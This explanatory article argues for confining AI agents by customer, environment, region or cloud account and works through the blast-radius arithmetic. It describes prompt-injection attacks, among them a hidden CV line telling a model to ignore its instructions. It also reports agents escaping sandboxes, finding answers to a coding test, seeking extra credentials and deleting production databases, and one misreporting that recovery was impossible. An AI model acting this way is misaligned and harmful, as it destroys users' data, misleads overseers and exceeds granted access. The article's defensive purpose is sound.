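# Dividing an AI agent's access by customer, region or account

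## What a cell is, and why agents are confined to one

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by operating other software. A company can give one agent access to all its systems, or it can run many copies and limit each to one customer's data, one geographic region or one cloud account. If a copy makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it, it can damage only its own part, which cloud engineers call a cell. They developed cell-based architecture years before companies had agents of this kind, to keep one failure from taking a service down for every customer.

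### Agents, credentials and tenants

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a system that combines a model with tools, outside data sources, memory and a way of planning, and that acts towards a goal without continuous human intervention. An agent instance is one running copy of such a system. The same model can drive thousands of instances at once, and a company need not give them all the same access.

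A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or looking up a reservation. The model writes a request that names the tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software then executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that the model generates these values just as it generates the rest of its output. The user does not choose them directly, and they depend on everything in the model's context window, which is all the text it can currently read, including documents that strangers wrote.

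A credential is the password, key or token that a service checks before it carries out a request. Since the service normally checks the credential and not the reason for the request, an instance can do whatever its credentials permit, however narrow its task. Its reach is everything it could read or change with the credentials and connections available to it, and engineers often call the harm it could do within that reach its blast radius. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can open all meeting data, although it needs only the data of the people who ask it for help.

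A tenant is one of several customers that share a system. In the hotel software that Baig and colleagues studied, each hotel is a tenant. An entitlement is the set of tenants that a person or service may access. A receptionist's entitlement might contain one hotel, while a hotel group's contains all the hotels it operates.

In cloud computing, customers rent computers in a provider's data centres. A region is a geographic area in which the provider runs a group of those data centres. A cloud account is an administrative container with its own resources and permissions, and a large company may have many. Google's equivalent is the project. In Google Cloud's reference design *Multi-tenant agentic AI system*, a retailer deploys one customer-service agent for its electronics division and another for its home goods division, each in a separate project. Each agent works from its own division's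 specifications, warranties and return policies.

### From ships to cloud services

Bulkheads divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments, so that a breach floods only one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used bulkheads as its model in *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture*, published in September 2023. By then, its own teams had used the design for more than a decade. According to an article on downes.ca, AWS gave public talks on the subject in 2018 and 2022, and DoorDash and Roblox were among the companies that adopted cells after severe outages.

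In AWS's design, a cell is a complete, independent copy of the service that handles a share of the requests. Cells share no data and ideally make no calls to one another. A cell router assigns each request to a cell using a partition key, an attribute that most requests already carry, such as the customer's ID. AWS wants the router to be as thin as possible because every customer's requests pass through it. Administrators create, change and remove cells through the control plane. If a service outgrows its five cells, for example, the control plane sets up a sixth and updates the router. The router and the new cell then handle requests without the control plane.

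In an AWS example, 10 cells serve 100 requests. If one cell fails, 90% of the requests are unaffected, whereas the same failure in an undivided service could stop all of them. Dividing a service need not require more machines, since an application with 30 hosts can group those hosts into cells, but AWS lists higher cost and complexity among the disadvantages. Failures still occur, but the division concentrates them on a few customers. AWS asks readers to consider whether they would rather have every customer see 5% of requests fail or have 5% of customers see all of them fail.

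AWS also claims that cells make outages rarer. A cell has a maximum size, so engineers can load-test one to its breaking point, which is usually too expensive to do with a whole service. They can also release a new version to a single cell and roll it back if it fails.

### Errors and attacks

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that disables security updates because they require a restart and its goal is to keep the system running as much of the time as possible. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports real cases in which its Claude models broke out of a sandbox (a closed environment for running code) to finish a task, and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. According to Anthropic, weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger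 models make fewer errors but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a more mundane case, which the security company NordLayer observed. A coding assistant had instructions to take an access token from a configuration file. The file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, so the assistant retrieved all the environment variables on the computer, including other passwords, though nobody had asked it to and no attacker was involved.

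Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The Russian news outlet RIAMO, in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, reports that Cyera's researchers reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, that 344 of these concerned companies, and that they found real damage in 137, including 65 cases of deleted data. RIAMO also mentions the agent that deleted the live database of PocketOS in April 2026. The study is decent evidence that agents cause damage without an attacker, but poor evidence of how often, because the figures of 188 and 137 are hard to reconcile and Cyera sells data security.

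The other danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them, hoping the agent will follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can steer a model has direct access to every tool the model can call.

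Injection is worse than error in one respect. An attacker looks for the most valuable thing the agent can reach, whereas a mistaken agent damages whatever is in the way of its goal, which may be trivial. Limiting the agent's reach helps against both. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials. If they never enter the environment where the agent runs, the agent cannot leak them, whatever caused the attempt.

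### Why an instruction cannot be the boundary

The easiest way to keep an agent to one customer is to write "work only on this customer's data" in its prompt. Baig and colleagues reject this because the instruction is itself text in the context window and has no more authority there than an attacker's text. David C compares this weakness to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. For this reason, David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection.

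The instruction is unreliable even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to reach their objectives. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to filter data by the user's permissions before it reaches the model. An agent should not be able to open a record that the person it works for cannot open in the normal application.

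Baig and colleagues point out that testing whether an agent follows the instruction can bound its failure rate but cannot show that failure is impossible. Suppose an agent stays with the right customer in all of 1,000 independent trials. The highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3%. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could therefore stray up to 30 times a day and still have passed the test. The bound also holds only for requests like the ones in the trials, and an attacker can write one that the testers never imagined.

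Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in about 5–6% of cases. In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher got an employee to paste a malicious prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so the model had nothing suspicious to detect.

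Instructions and training are still worth having, since they make failures less frequent. Anthropic says that defences in the model influence what an agent tends to do, while the environment determines what it can do.

Human approval of each step could also serve as the boundary, but unlike a boundary in the environment, it depends on people paying attention, and the evidence on it is mixed. According to RIAMO, Cyera estimates that mandatory confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents. However, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Both findings can be true if confirmation works for a few drastic actions but becomes less effective when it covers everything.

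### Containing faults and limiting access

Cell-based architecture seems to offer such a boundary, but cloud engineers didn't design it to contain AI agents. AWS writes that cells mainly help against excessive load and faulty releases, neither of which actively tries to escape a cell, as an agent might. A flood of requests exhausts the servers it reaches, and a bug crashes the copies of the program that contain it. If each cell has its own servers and database, these failures stay in the cell where they started.

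Traditional cells hold ordinary programs, whose behaviour follows from their source code. Baig and colleagues note that an adversary who wants such a program to ask for another customer's data must first change the code or steal its credential. A program can therefore hold a credential for ten cells and use it on only one for years, because its code does nothing else. An agent chooses its actions anew for each task, partly on the basis of text that outsiders can influence. If something blocks its way, it may use any extra credential it holds to finish the task. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that no one had ordered an attack when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the agents crossed security boundaries while trying to succeed at a test.

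A service might have ten cells, each with its own servers and database, but one administrator key that works in all of them. This design limits outages, because a bad release in one cell leaves the other nine running. It does not limit access, so an agent in one cell that holds the key can delete all ten databases.

An agent instance therefore needs credentials that do not work in other cells and no network path to those cells. Nothing in its environment should give it a way around either restriction. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a scheduling component that a customer-support agent uses, then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds because the company has separated its agents poorly. The directorate's guide recommends isolation and segmentation to limit the blast radius of agent failures.

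AWS's design already includes some of this. AWS encourages a separate cloud account for each cell and advises against shared databases and calls between cells. The KernelTalks blog post *Cell based architecture on AWS part 1* cites other AWS guidance in which a bad actor wipes one cell's database and destroys a tenth of the service's data, so the designers had given some thought to deliberate harm. But AWS accepts some dependencies between cells when they are few or temporary. That is reasonable for ordinary software, where the concern is how likely two cells are to fail together. An agent, or anyone steering it, can use a temporary opening for as long as it exists.

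### Harm that a cell leaves untouched

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A cell limits how far the damage spreads, by an amount that depends on how the company divides its customers and systems, but leaves the likelihood roughly unchanged. AWS's claim that cells make outages rarer does not carry over well to agents. It rests on testing cells at their maximum load and releasing new versions gradually. Gradual release can catch a bad new model or prompt early, but a model that misreads one request in a thousand will presumably do so in a cell of any size.

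A compromised agent can damage or leak everything inside its cell. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork runs the code that the agent writes in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can see only the folders the user has shared with it. Anthropic says that a compromised Claude could still damage whatever is in the shared folder. An outside researcher showed that it could also leak the contents. A malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because it went to Anthropic's own address, which the virtual machine must be able to contact for the product to work.

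## Dividing by customer, environment, region or account

A company that wants to confine its agent instances must first decide how to divide them into cells. It can divide by customer, environment (test or live), region or cloud account, each of which limits a different kind of harm. It can also combine these, for example by giving each large customer its own account.

| Dividing line | Harm it confines | What enforces it | Tasks that cut across it | How it fails |
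|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | An agent leaks or damages another customer's data | Credentials that open one customer's records | Reports on all customers, software maintenance | One customer outgrows its cell, or an engineering agent works on everyone's data |
| Environment | An experiment destroys live data | Separate databases and credentials for testing and live use | Publishing a new version, investigating a live fault | A test agent finds a credential that works on live systems |
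| Region | An outage spreads | Separate data centres, though only an added policy limits access | Managing domain names and permissions, which are global | A role works in every region by default |
| Account | An agent changes or reads things outside its account | The cloud provider, which refuses outside credentials unless the account accepts them | Tracing a fault through several accounts | Every account trusts the same central role |

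### Customer

AWS advises engineers to choose a partition key that follows the grain of the service, meaning the natural way to split the work so that few requests need more than one part. Hotel software divides naturally by hotel, because a booking, its payment and the guest's complaint all concern the same one. If the company divided by date instead, an agent that moved a reservation from March to April would need access to two cells. AWS accepts that some requests will need more than one cell under any key, but it wants them to be a minority, and it suggests sending them back through the cell router so that cells never call each other directly.

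An agent instance whose credentials give it access to only one hotel's records cannot show that hotel's guests another hotel's bookings, but this restriction does not protect the hotel's own records from the instance. Dividing access by customer also does not cover engineering work, because an agent that repairs the booking database is not working for any particular hotel.

Dividing by customer is a problem when one customer outgrows a cell. In AWS's example, a cell can handle 10,000 transactions per second and a single customer needs more. AWS suggests adding a second attribute to the partition key, so that a hotel group might have one cell for its French hotels and another for its Spanish ones. Each agent instance can then reach less of the group's data, but a head-office request about all the hotels has to go to several cells, and something must combine the answers. A customer that is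 large but still fits in one cell can have that cell to itself, and AWS says a surprising number of customers will pay for this.

AWS also recommends an override table, which sends chosen customers to chosen cells regardless of the normal rule. AWS mentions quarantine as one use, and a company could use the table to isolate a customer whose documents it suspects contain injected instructions.

While engineers move a customer to a new cell, agents in both the old and new cells can read the customer's records. In AWS's outline, engineers copy the data to the new cell, make that copy the authoritative one, redirect requests to it and then remove the old data. Forgetting the last step hardly matters for limiting outages, but it matters a lot for limiting access, because the old cell's agents can still read data they no longer need.

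### Environment

Software companies usually test changes on a separate copy of a service, in a development or staging environment, while the production environment runs the live service and holds the live data. An agent that writes software will make mistakes before it produces something that works, and this division lets it make them where they do little harm.

In July 2025, Replit, whose agent builds apps from a user's descriptions, used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, had been building an app with the agent for nine days when it deleted the database. According to his account on SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after a query returned empty results, although he had told it eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. The deletion removed 1,206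 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told him that recovery was impossible, but a backup existed and he got the data back.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically to rule out a repeat, according to The Stack. A later Digital Watch article, *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, reports that the separation applied to all new apps and that developers had to move changes into production by hand.

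Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can still read live data in most apps through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This separation protects Lemkin's records from deletion, but an attacker who steered the agent could still use it to read them.

When a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the development database, such as adding or deleting columns. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If a column was renamed and the user doesn't confirm this, the data in it is lost.

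Older apps still used Replit's previous system, in which copying an app also copied the address and password of its database, so the original and the copy worked on the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

Separating staging from production does not protect production if a credential works in both. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, was working in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent looked for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. The company's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it allowed every operation on Railway, the cloud platform that stored the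 company's data. With one request, the agent deleted the production database and the backups, which were on the same storage volume.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the token's permissions are enough to explain how the damage was possible. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes hours of disruption for the rental companies and says that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, but Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered. Dividing customer-service agents by customer would not have helped the rental companies, because none of them had given the agent its task. Giving each company a separate storage volume might have helped, since the agent deleted only one volume.

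### Region

Regions are good at containing outages. AWS says a service outage is highly unlikely to span several of them, and it wants well-separated cells to contain failures about as well. Regions are less good at limiting access. A program in AWS typically gets its permissions by taking on a role, an identity with a set of permissions, for which AWS issues temporary credentials. According to AWS, these credentials work in any region the account has enabled, and most regions are enabled by default.

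The region is a setting in the program's request. Suppose a company sets up an agent instance to look after its databases in Frankfurt and gives it a role that can delete databases. If the agent puts Ireland in the request instead, AWS will delete the Irish database unless a policy prevents it. A role whose permissions name particular databases avoids this problem, but the limit then comes from the list of databases, not the region setting.

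An administrator can restrict a role by region with the condition aws:RequestedRegion, which compares the region in a request with a list. AWS publishes an example policy that refuses requests outside four European regions. The policy grants no permissions, so the role still needs other policies that allow specific actions. It also exempts four services: IAM (which manages permissions), Route 53 (domain names), CloudFront (delivery of web content) and AWS Support. Each has a single worldwide address in the eastern United States, so without the exemption the policy would block European staff and programs from using them.

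Because of these exemptions, an agent whose role allows changes in IAM could create a second role without the regional restriction and then act anywhere. An agent that can edit Route 53 can redirect the company's web addresses for users worldwide. A company can apply the restriction to many accounts at once through Control Tower, a tool for administering them, so that it also covers new roles. But AWS exempts many more services in that version, along with one administrative role, so an agent that obtained that role would have no regional limit.

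AWS separates some regions strictly by default. According to AWS's *Partitions*, it groups regions into partitions with separate copies of IAM, and credentials from one partition do not work in another. Ordinary commercial regions form one partition, the regions in China another, and GovCloud, for the US government, a third. Frankfurt and Ireland are in the same partition, so this border does not separate them.

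Some companies divide access by region because of laws about where data may be stored or processed. An agent complicates this because its model may run in a different place from the data. AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in a customer's cloud systems, reads operational data from every region of the accounts it can access. AWS stores the agent's data in the region where the customer set it up, but may send the model's input and output elsewhere for processing. Requests from the European Union stay there, while those from the Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo regions may go anywhere in the world. AWS says a customer's own policies restricting content to certain regions do not affect where this processing happens.

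### Account

An account limits access more reliably than a region because a role's permissions normally apply only within its own account. A role in account A can do nothing in account B until B's administrators give it access, usually by creating a role in B that A's role may assume. AWS also sets many quotas per account, so an agent that starts thousands of servers by mistake uses up only its own account's quota. A separate account for each cell therefore fits AWS's ideal of cells that share nothing.

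Trust between accounts can undo the separation. *AWS DevOps Agent*, an article on AWS's re:Post site, shows a statement that a company can add to each of its accounts to let one role in a central account enter them. If 20 accounts contain the statement, anyone who steers an agent with that role can enter all 20. What the agent can do in each account depends on the permissions granted there. The article advises companies never to share roles between production, staging and development, and to review the trust between accounts every quarter. A review could catch trust that someone added for one investigation and never removed.

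AWS DevOps Agent explicitly divides access using Agent Spaces. AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* describes a Space as a container that defines which accounts the agent can access, which outside tools it can connect to and which employees can use it. Each Space has its own roles, and investigation data in one Space is not visible from another. AWS suggests separate Spaces for different teams, environments, services or legal requirements, so a company can use them for several of the divisions in the table.

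A Space has one primary account and can have secondary accounts. The agent's role in the primary account gives it access to that account's resources and to the roles in the secondary accounts. AWS suggests using a dedicated account as the primary and connecting the accounts that run the company's applications as secondaries, so the agent starts in an account that contains little of value. Adding a secondary account requires administrative access to it, so a team cannot attach another team's account without help from someone who controls it.

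The company's IAM settings determine how strictly a Space limits the agent's access. AWS says that the agent applies its own internal limits even if its role has broader permissions, but also that IAM policies are the only way to truly limit what it can access. The product shows customers a map of their applications, but AWS warns that the map does not include everything the agent can reach, so a company that relied on it could underestimate the agent's access. In the version that customers activate through AWS Support, AWS confines each Space to a single account, so there is no trust between accounts to check.

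Agent Spaces mostly limit what the agent can read. The agent's built-in tools can open tickets and support cases but cannot otherwise change a customer's resources, so they could not cause a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Tools that the company adds itself might be able to. Leaks are still possible in principle, because the agent reads logs and resource tags. An attacker who can write to a log in one account could plant an instruction there to copy information from another account into a ticket. AWS has safeguards against this, but asks customers to make sure the data sources they connect are trustworthy. Companies that collect the logs of all their accounts in a single account face a similar problem, because an agent with access to that account can read about all the others.

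An agent may not need permissions in another account if it can ask an agent there to do the work. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* against relying on separate networks alone, since any agent that can reach another's address could then give it instructions. It recommends that each agent check the caller's identity and accept requests only from a list of approved callers.

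### The Kiro incident

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on an AWS outage in December 2025, based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

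Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The failure affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. It rejected the Financial Times's claim that a second incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

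The two accounts are largely compatible. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, although it calls this a coincidence, and it told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The role made the deletion possible, and Kiro, if the sources are right, chose to carry it out. The Decoder sees a tension between the new safeguards and Amazon's claim of simple user error, but peer review is also an ordinary remedy for user error, so its introduction is weak evidence either way.

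A separate identity for the agent would have helped if that identity had fewer permissions than the engineer. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* points out that an agent on a user's laptop inherits all of the user's permissions, while an agent in the cloud can run under its own role. A tool that uses an engineer's permissions also inherits any mistake in the engineer's role.

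The damage stayed in one service in one region, but it is unclear whether a boundary stopped it from spreading. The region was one of two in mainland China, which form their own partition. If the engineer's credentials came from that partition, they would not have worked in AWS's regions outside China. But that would not explain why the other Chinese region was unaffected, or why other services in the same region kept running. Either narrower limits on the role or a separate account for Cost Explorer might explain both.

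The task may also have been local. Kiro was changing one environment and, by the sources' account, deleted it and tried to rebuild it, which would have caused the same damage without a boundary. This seems the likelier explanation, because neither side describes Kiro trying to reach anything else, and Amazon itself says the role was too broad. A log of requests that AWS refused would be better evidence that a boundary worked.

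Amazon said its systems had let a later mistake by an engineering team have "broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that this reference no longer appeared by the time of the meeting the documents were prepared for. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

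## How much a division limits the damage

The total damage from agents depends on the number of incidents and how many customers each one harms. Dividing customers into cells reduces the harm per incident but can also lead to more incidents, so a company has to work out both.

A hypothetical company has N customers and one agent instance that can reach all of them. An event here means an error or attack that harms every customer the instance can reach. This is pessimistic about errors, since a mistaken agent may delete one record and stop. It is more realistic about attacks, because one successful injection exposes everything the caller is entitled to access, as Baig and colleagues point out. *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025) also uses the worst case to define the blast radius.

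If the company splits its N customers into k equal cells, each with its own agent instance, the most customers a single event can affect falls from N to N/k. With 200 customers and 20 cells, it falls from 200 to 10. This requires only that no instance can leave its cell. All figures for this company are calculated, so they are only as accurate as their assumptions.

### When the expected total falls too

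Dividing an agent's access can shrink the worst case without reducing the total harm over a year. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* explains that a system with n cells will have n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact, which leaves the total unchanged. This is true if every cell fails at the same rate, however few customers it serves.

Suppose an agent tidies the company's records once a night, and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping every record the agent can reach. A single instance would wipe all 200 customers' records about once in 1,000 nights. Twenty instances with access to 10 customers each would cause about 20 wipes in that time. The expected total is 200 customers in both cases.

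AWS still expects cells to be a net benefit, arguing that they make failures both rarer and shorter. The first claim doesn't fit agents well, but the second probably applies to them, since engineers can restore 10 customers' records faster than 200.

An agent that answers customers' requests is different, because 20 instances share the requests that one instance would otherwise have handled. If the company receives 10,000 requests a day and 1 in 100,000 causes an event, an event will happen about every ten days, with or without cells. Each event harms 200 customers without the division and 10 with it, so the expected total falls by a factor of 20. In general, if T tasks each go wrong with probability q, the expected harm is qTN customers in an undivided company with N customers and qTN/k in one divided into k cells. Baig and colleagues also multiply failure rate by request volume to estimate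 the number of disclosures between tenants. The reduction by a factor of k assumes that a request is equally likely to go wrong in a small cell and a large one.

How much a division limits an attack depends on how easily the attacker can repeat it in other cells. An attacker who manages to plant one document in one customer's files reaches all 200 customers without the division, but only the 10 in that customer's cell with it. An attacker who can easily email all 200 customers can try the same injection in every cell, and the division then protects only the cells where the injection fails.

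Dividing access makes large losses rarer, even when the expected total loss stays the same. In the nightly example, the chance of losing all 200 customers' records on any night is 1 in 1,000 with one instance. With 20 instances, it would be 1 in 10⁶⁰ if they failed independently. Instances that run the same model on the same software do not fail independently, so the real chance is much higher.

### Failures that strike every cell

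A common-cause failure is one fault that affects several cells because they share a component, a model or an update. This is a long-standing problem in redundant systems. Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020) write in *Millions of Tiny Databases* that redundancy does not make a service more available if failures are highly correlated, and that identical copies of a program in the same state tend to hit the same bug at the same time.

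Agents that run the same model can fail in similar ways. Baig and colleagues disguised a request for another hotel's data as a system directive. The request worked in all 18 trials on an older OpenAI model and all 18 on a Google model, but failed in all 15 trials on three newer OpenAI models. A company that ran the older OpenAI model in all its cells should therefore expect the same request to work in any of them.

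The simplest way to include such failures is an assumption from reliability engineering. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model of that name assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. Let c be the share of events that strike all cells. Those events harm N customers each and the others harm N/k, so the average harm per event is:

cN + (1 − c)N/k

For the company with 200 customers, this gives the following averages.

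| Cells | Customers per cell | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 41.6 | 56 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 11.9 | 29 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 24.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20.9 |

With 20 cells, the average event harms 10 customers if nothing is shared and 29 if one event in ten strikes every cell (c = 0.1). Doubling the number of cells lowers the average only from 29 to 24.5, and no number of cells can bring it below cN, which is 20 customers here. Halving c to 0.05 and keeping 20 cells lowers it to 19.5, so the company would do better to remove shared weaknesses than to add cells. Events that strike every cell account for more of the average harm than events confined to one cell once the number of cells, k, is greater than (1 − c)/c, which is 9 for c = 0.1 and 99 for c = 0.01.

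The table keeps c fixed as the number of cells grows. That is reasonable if the number of local failures depends only on the number of tasks, because adding cells then doesn't change it. If each new instance adds failures of its own, c falls as the company adds cells. The average harm per event also falls, but the expected total harm does not.

Published figures for the beta factor cannot be used as values of c. Beta is the share of one component's failures that have a common cause, whereas c is a share of all events in the system. In a system of 20 cells where 10% of each cell's failures have a common cause, c is only about 0.0055, because each shared failure is one event that appears in the histories of all 20 cells, while each local failure appears in only one.

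A company could estimate c from its own incidents, but it would need many of them. After 30 incidents that each stayed in one cell, c could still be as high as 0.1 at 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of incidents). With 20 cells, an incident would affect 10 customers on average if c were 0 and 29 if c were 0.1.

Real failures can also affect several cells but not all of them. In April 2011, according to Brooker and colleagues, a mistaken network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one AWS availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region) unavailable. The resulting flood of requests overloaded the control plane, which affected the storage service's management functions across the region. More detailed models give separate shares to failures of two cells, three cells and so on, but few companies will have enough incidents to estimate those shares.

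### Unequal cells and customers

Customers grow at different speeds, so cells that start out equal become unequal. Begg and Kang warn that unbalanced cells cancel the benefit of a smaller blast radius.

Suppose the 200 customers are divided into 20 cells, but one cell has 105 of them and the other 19 have 5 each. The worst event then harms 105 customers, compared with 10 if the cells were equal. If events occur in proportion to tasks and every customer sends the same number of requests, 52.5% of events happen in the large cell and the average event harms 57.5 customers. Three or four equal cells would do about as well. The large cell raises the average so much because it has more events and each one harms more customers.

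Customers also differ in how much data they have, and Baig and colleagues found that the amount per tenant varied by several orders of magnitude. If one hotel group owns 40% of all bookings, the cell that holds the group contains at least 40% of the bookings, however many cells the company creates. Only splitting the group's bookings across cells can lower that figure.

Entitlements are also uneven, so an agent that takes on the full entitlement of a large hotel group can reach every hotel in it, even if the average user can reach only a few.

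### Harm that is not proportional to the number of customers

So far, an event that harms 200 customers has counted as 20 times as bad as one that harms 10, but it may be much worse. Suppose one engineer restores one customer's data at a time and needs an hour for each. If an event harms 200 customers, the last one waits 200 hours, and their waits add up to 20,100 hours. If it harms 10, the waits add up to 55 hours. Even if dividing access leads to 20 events that each harm 10 customers, the total wait is 1,100 hours, about an eighteenth as long, provided the engineer finishes the repairs from each event before the next one. A company may also survive losing the trust of 10 customers but not of all 200.

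Recovery can take less work when incidents are fewer and larger. *Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) reports that many data centre operators prefer to lose data rarely, even if they lose more each time, because finding the missing data in a backup or computing it again takes about the same effort whether the loss is large or small. An engineering lead at Facebook said that, for a given amount of unavailable data per year, he wanted as few incidents as possible. Luiz André Barroso of Google thought the preference would vary, since small, frequent losses put less strain on a storage system while it recovers.

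Cidon and colleagues designed a way to place copies of data that suits the Facebook engineer's preference. In their example, a cluster of 5,000 servers has one power outage a year. The cluster loses about 344 MB in each outage with the usual random placement, and 64 GB about once every 625 years with their placement.

Investigating an agent's mistake also takes a minimum amount of staff time, however small the mistake, so 20 small incidents can take more time than one large one. This is a good reason not to create many instances that each bring their own failures. It is a weaker reason to accept a large leak, because storage operators can often recover lost data, but nobody can take back data an attacker has copied.

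### Small and large cells

According to AWS, a cell must be large enough for the biggest customer's workload and for economies of scale, but small enough for engineers to test at full load. Smaller cells also stay further below the quotas that AWS sets for each account. With larger cells, there are fewer copies of the service to run, and AWS notes that operating five is easier than operating 10, 20 or 30.

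Small cells also need more spare capacity. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives the example of eight workers, which could be servers, queues or databases. If one fails, the other seven can take over its work, so each can run at up to seven-eighths of its capacity. If engineers divide the eight into four pairs, a failed worker has only one partner to take over its work. Each worker can then safely run at only up to half capacity, so the eight together can do four workers' worth of work instead of seven.

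These costs arise mainly when each cell has its own servers. A cell that only limits an agent's access needs separate credentials, which usually cost less than servers. The company could therefore run ten groups of servers with 20 customers each and still restrict every agent instance to one customer.

Each added cell reduces the expected harm by less than the one before but costs the same, so there is a best number of cells. Suppose there are e events a year however many cells there are, each customer harmed costs h, and each cell costs g a year. With N customers, the total cost is lowest when the number of cells, k, is the square root of eh(1 − c)N/g. With 200 customers, four events a year, £1,000 per customer harmed, £5,000 per cell and c = 0.1, the best number is 12. Four times as many events would justify only twice as many cells. These prices are invented, and the formula leaves out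 the extra cost of very large events, which would justify more cells. If every instance instead brings its own failures, adding cells does not lower the expected harm, and the company would have to justify them by the large events they prevent.

AWS has gone as far as giving each storage volume its own cell. Brooker and colleagues describe Physalia, a database that tracks which copy of each volume is current. Every cell runs on seven servers, but each server takes part in many cells, which makes it practical to run millions of them. After Physalia replaced an older system in one data centre, volumes reached their records on the first attempt more often, a statistically clear improvement. But AWS changed the whole design at once, so the size of the cells may explain only part of the improvement.

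### Shuffle sharding

Physalia's cells share servers but use different combinations of them. Shuffle sharding does the same for customers, giving each its own combination of machines. This greatly reduces the effect of some outages but can make leaks worse.

Suppose there are eight data stores and each customer's data is on two of them. With fixed pairs, stores 1 and 2 serve one quarter of the customers, stores 3 and 4 another, and so on. If one customer sends a request that crashes every store that handles it, both stores in that customer's pair fail and a quarter of all customers lose service.

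Shuffle sharding uses every possible pair of stores, and eight stores form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The same request still crashes two stores, but if customers are spread evenly over the pairs, only 1 in 28 has both copies on them. Customers who used only one of the crashed stores can switch to their other store. AWS stresses that this works only if customers' software tries the other store when the first does not respond. An older AWS post, *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 combinations because it counts stores 3 and 5 separately from stores 5 and 3.

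Under this arrangement, an agent that can read two stores can read the data of 46% of customers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. Each store appears in seven of the 28 pairs, and two stores together cover 13, since one pair contains both. These figures assume that each store has a full copy of its customers' data and that the agent's credentials open the whole store.

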